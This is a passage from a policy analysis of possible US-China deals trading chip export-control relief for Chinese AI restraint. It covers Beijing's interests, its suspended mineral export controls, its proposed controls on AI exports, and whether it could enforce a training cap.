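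Beijing also objects to treating relief as a favour. Asked in June about American plans to close loopholes in the chip rules, the Commerce Ministry urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). On this view, lifting the controls would end a wrong, and China should not have to give up anything in return. Chinese officials are more flexible in practice, and in 2025 they exchanged rare-earth magnets for chip-design software. But they would probably want an agreement in which each side removed its own restrictions and both accepted the same limit on AI, with no sentence making the removal conditional on the limit.

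Relief on chipmaking equipment would suit the policy much better than finished chips, and tariff cuts would not conflict with it.

### Chinese interests in favour of relief

Chinese AI companies would gain most quickly from export-control relief. Remler said the heads of leading laboratories had spoken openly for months about how much the compute shortage held them back at the frontier. The companies are also short of money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May that OpenAI was worth about $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each. Without more money, some of them could not use a large chip allowance even if both governments permitted it.

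The companies that complain most may not support an exchange, because a strict cap would forbid the training runs they want chips for. Beijing also overruled companies when it limited their H200 purchases, so their wishes are only a modest guide to its policy.

Some officials seem to want only an end to new restrictions, rather than relief from existing ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. This is her inference, but Chinese behaviour fits it. Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen within days of the new rule, and China kept exporting the minerals afterwards.

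Washington would give up little by agreeing to a freeze on new controls, since it would keep every restriction it already had. A freeze would also be compatible with China's self-reliance policy, because Chinese companies would not come to depend on anything new. I doubt Beijing would accept a training cap in return, but it might agree to joint work on testing or to a more useful incident channel.

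But Trump could not promise such a freeze for long. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects both presidents to strengthen their relationship before the new Congress arrives and Democrats press for tighter chip controls. Chen Hong, who directs an institute at East China Normal University, attributed the November rule to domestic political pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Washington. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they will wonder whether the officials they bargain with can control those who write the rules.

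Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, said more bluntly that the Shenzhen meeting, though the friendliest of the year, would not change America's choice to compete with China, and that "we need not harbor excessive illusions". A leadership that shares his view could still sign a deal if each step brought China enough immediate benefit to justify it. It would be reluctant to hold back its laboratories now for benefits that a later US president would have to deliver.

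### China's own export controls

Beijing has restrictions of its own to bargain with. Most were on hold in early December 2026, but the pauses were short enough that Beijing could soon threaten to use the restrictions again.

| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
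| Stricter checks on graphite for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for American military users | In force |
| Controls on 23 AI technologies | Proposed; public comment closed on 15 November |

Some of the minerals are more useful as threats than others. China mines only 36% of the world's antimony but produces about 80% of its natural graphite and nearly all its primary gallium, according to American estimates cited by The Straits Times. American buyers would therefore find other suppliers of antimony much sooner than other suppliers of gallium.

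Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's Commerce Ministry, described the latest suspension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A week earlier, the ministry had threatened countermeasures over US restrictions on remote access to chips, but it named no measure or deadline in the statement reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), which left it free to do nothing. Garcia Herrero thought new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, so Beijing would lose a lot by carrying out the threat.

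Beijing can also offer minerals instead of AI restraint in return for relief from chip controls, and it has already obtained some relief by easing its own export controls. It would rather supply magnets, which its companies profit from selling, than limit its AI laboratories. Washington could get AI restraint in return for chips only by refusing to trade the same relief for minerals, and American manufacturers who needed the minerals would press it to make that trade.

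The proposed AI controls are different because they cover technology that some Americans would like China to keep at home. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed controls on AI models, agents and computing clusters, as part of a revision covering 40 technologies in several industries. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the rules would apply when a company installed a model abroad that contained restricted technology. They would not apply to foreigners who used a Chinese model through a website or app, or to technology already published in papers or open-source releases. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

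With those exemptions, Beijing could not harm American users much by enforcing the controls. But it could use them to offer a narrower kind of restraint, by promising not to license the release of any model with dangerous hacking capabilities. The ministry said it wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Washington would value such a promise, and China would give up much less than under a cap, since its laboratories could still train such models and use them at home.

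Even this would conflict with another Chinese aim. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, and Schaefer thinks open release has become part of China's geopolitical position. She believes a major security incident could change Beijing's mind. She expects Beijing would then close off access and not disclose what had happened, judging by its handling of COVID-19. China would release fewer dangerous models, but an incident channel would be little use to Washington when it was most needed.

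### Whether Beijing could deliver

Chinese law does not yet include a training cap. Zhao says the safety framework that mentions self-improving models is guidance, while the binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can examine the data and algorithms behind such a service, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to monitor a model during training. These rules would largely not apply to a model that a laboratory used only for its own research, so a limit on automated research would need new rules.

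Beijing could impose a limit faster than Washington, where a president would probably need Congress to approve one. Chinese officials restricted H200 purchases by telling a handful of companies how many they could buy, and they could tell the same companies how large a model they could train. But Beijing could quietly cancel a private instruction, so Washington would probably want a published rule as well as inspectors.
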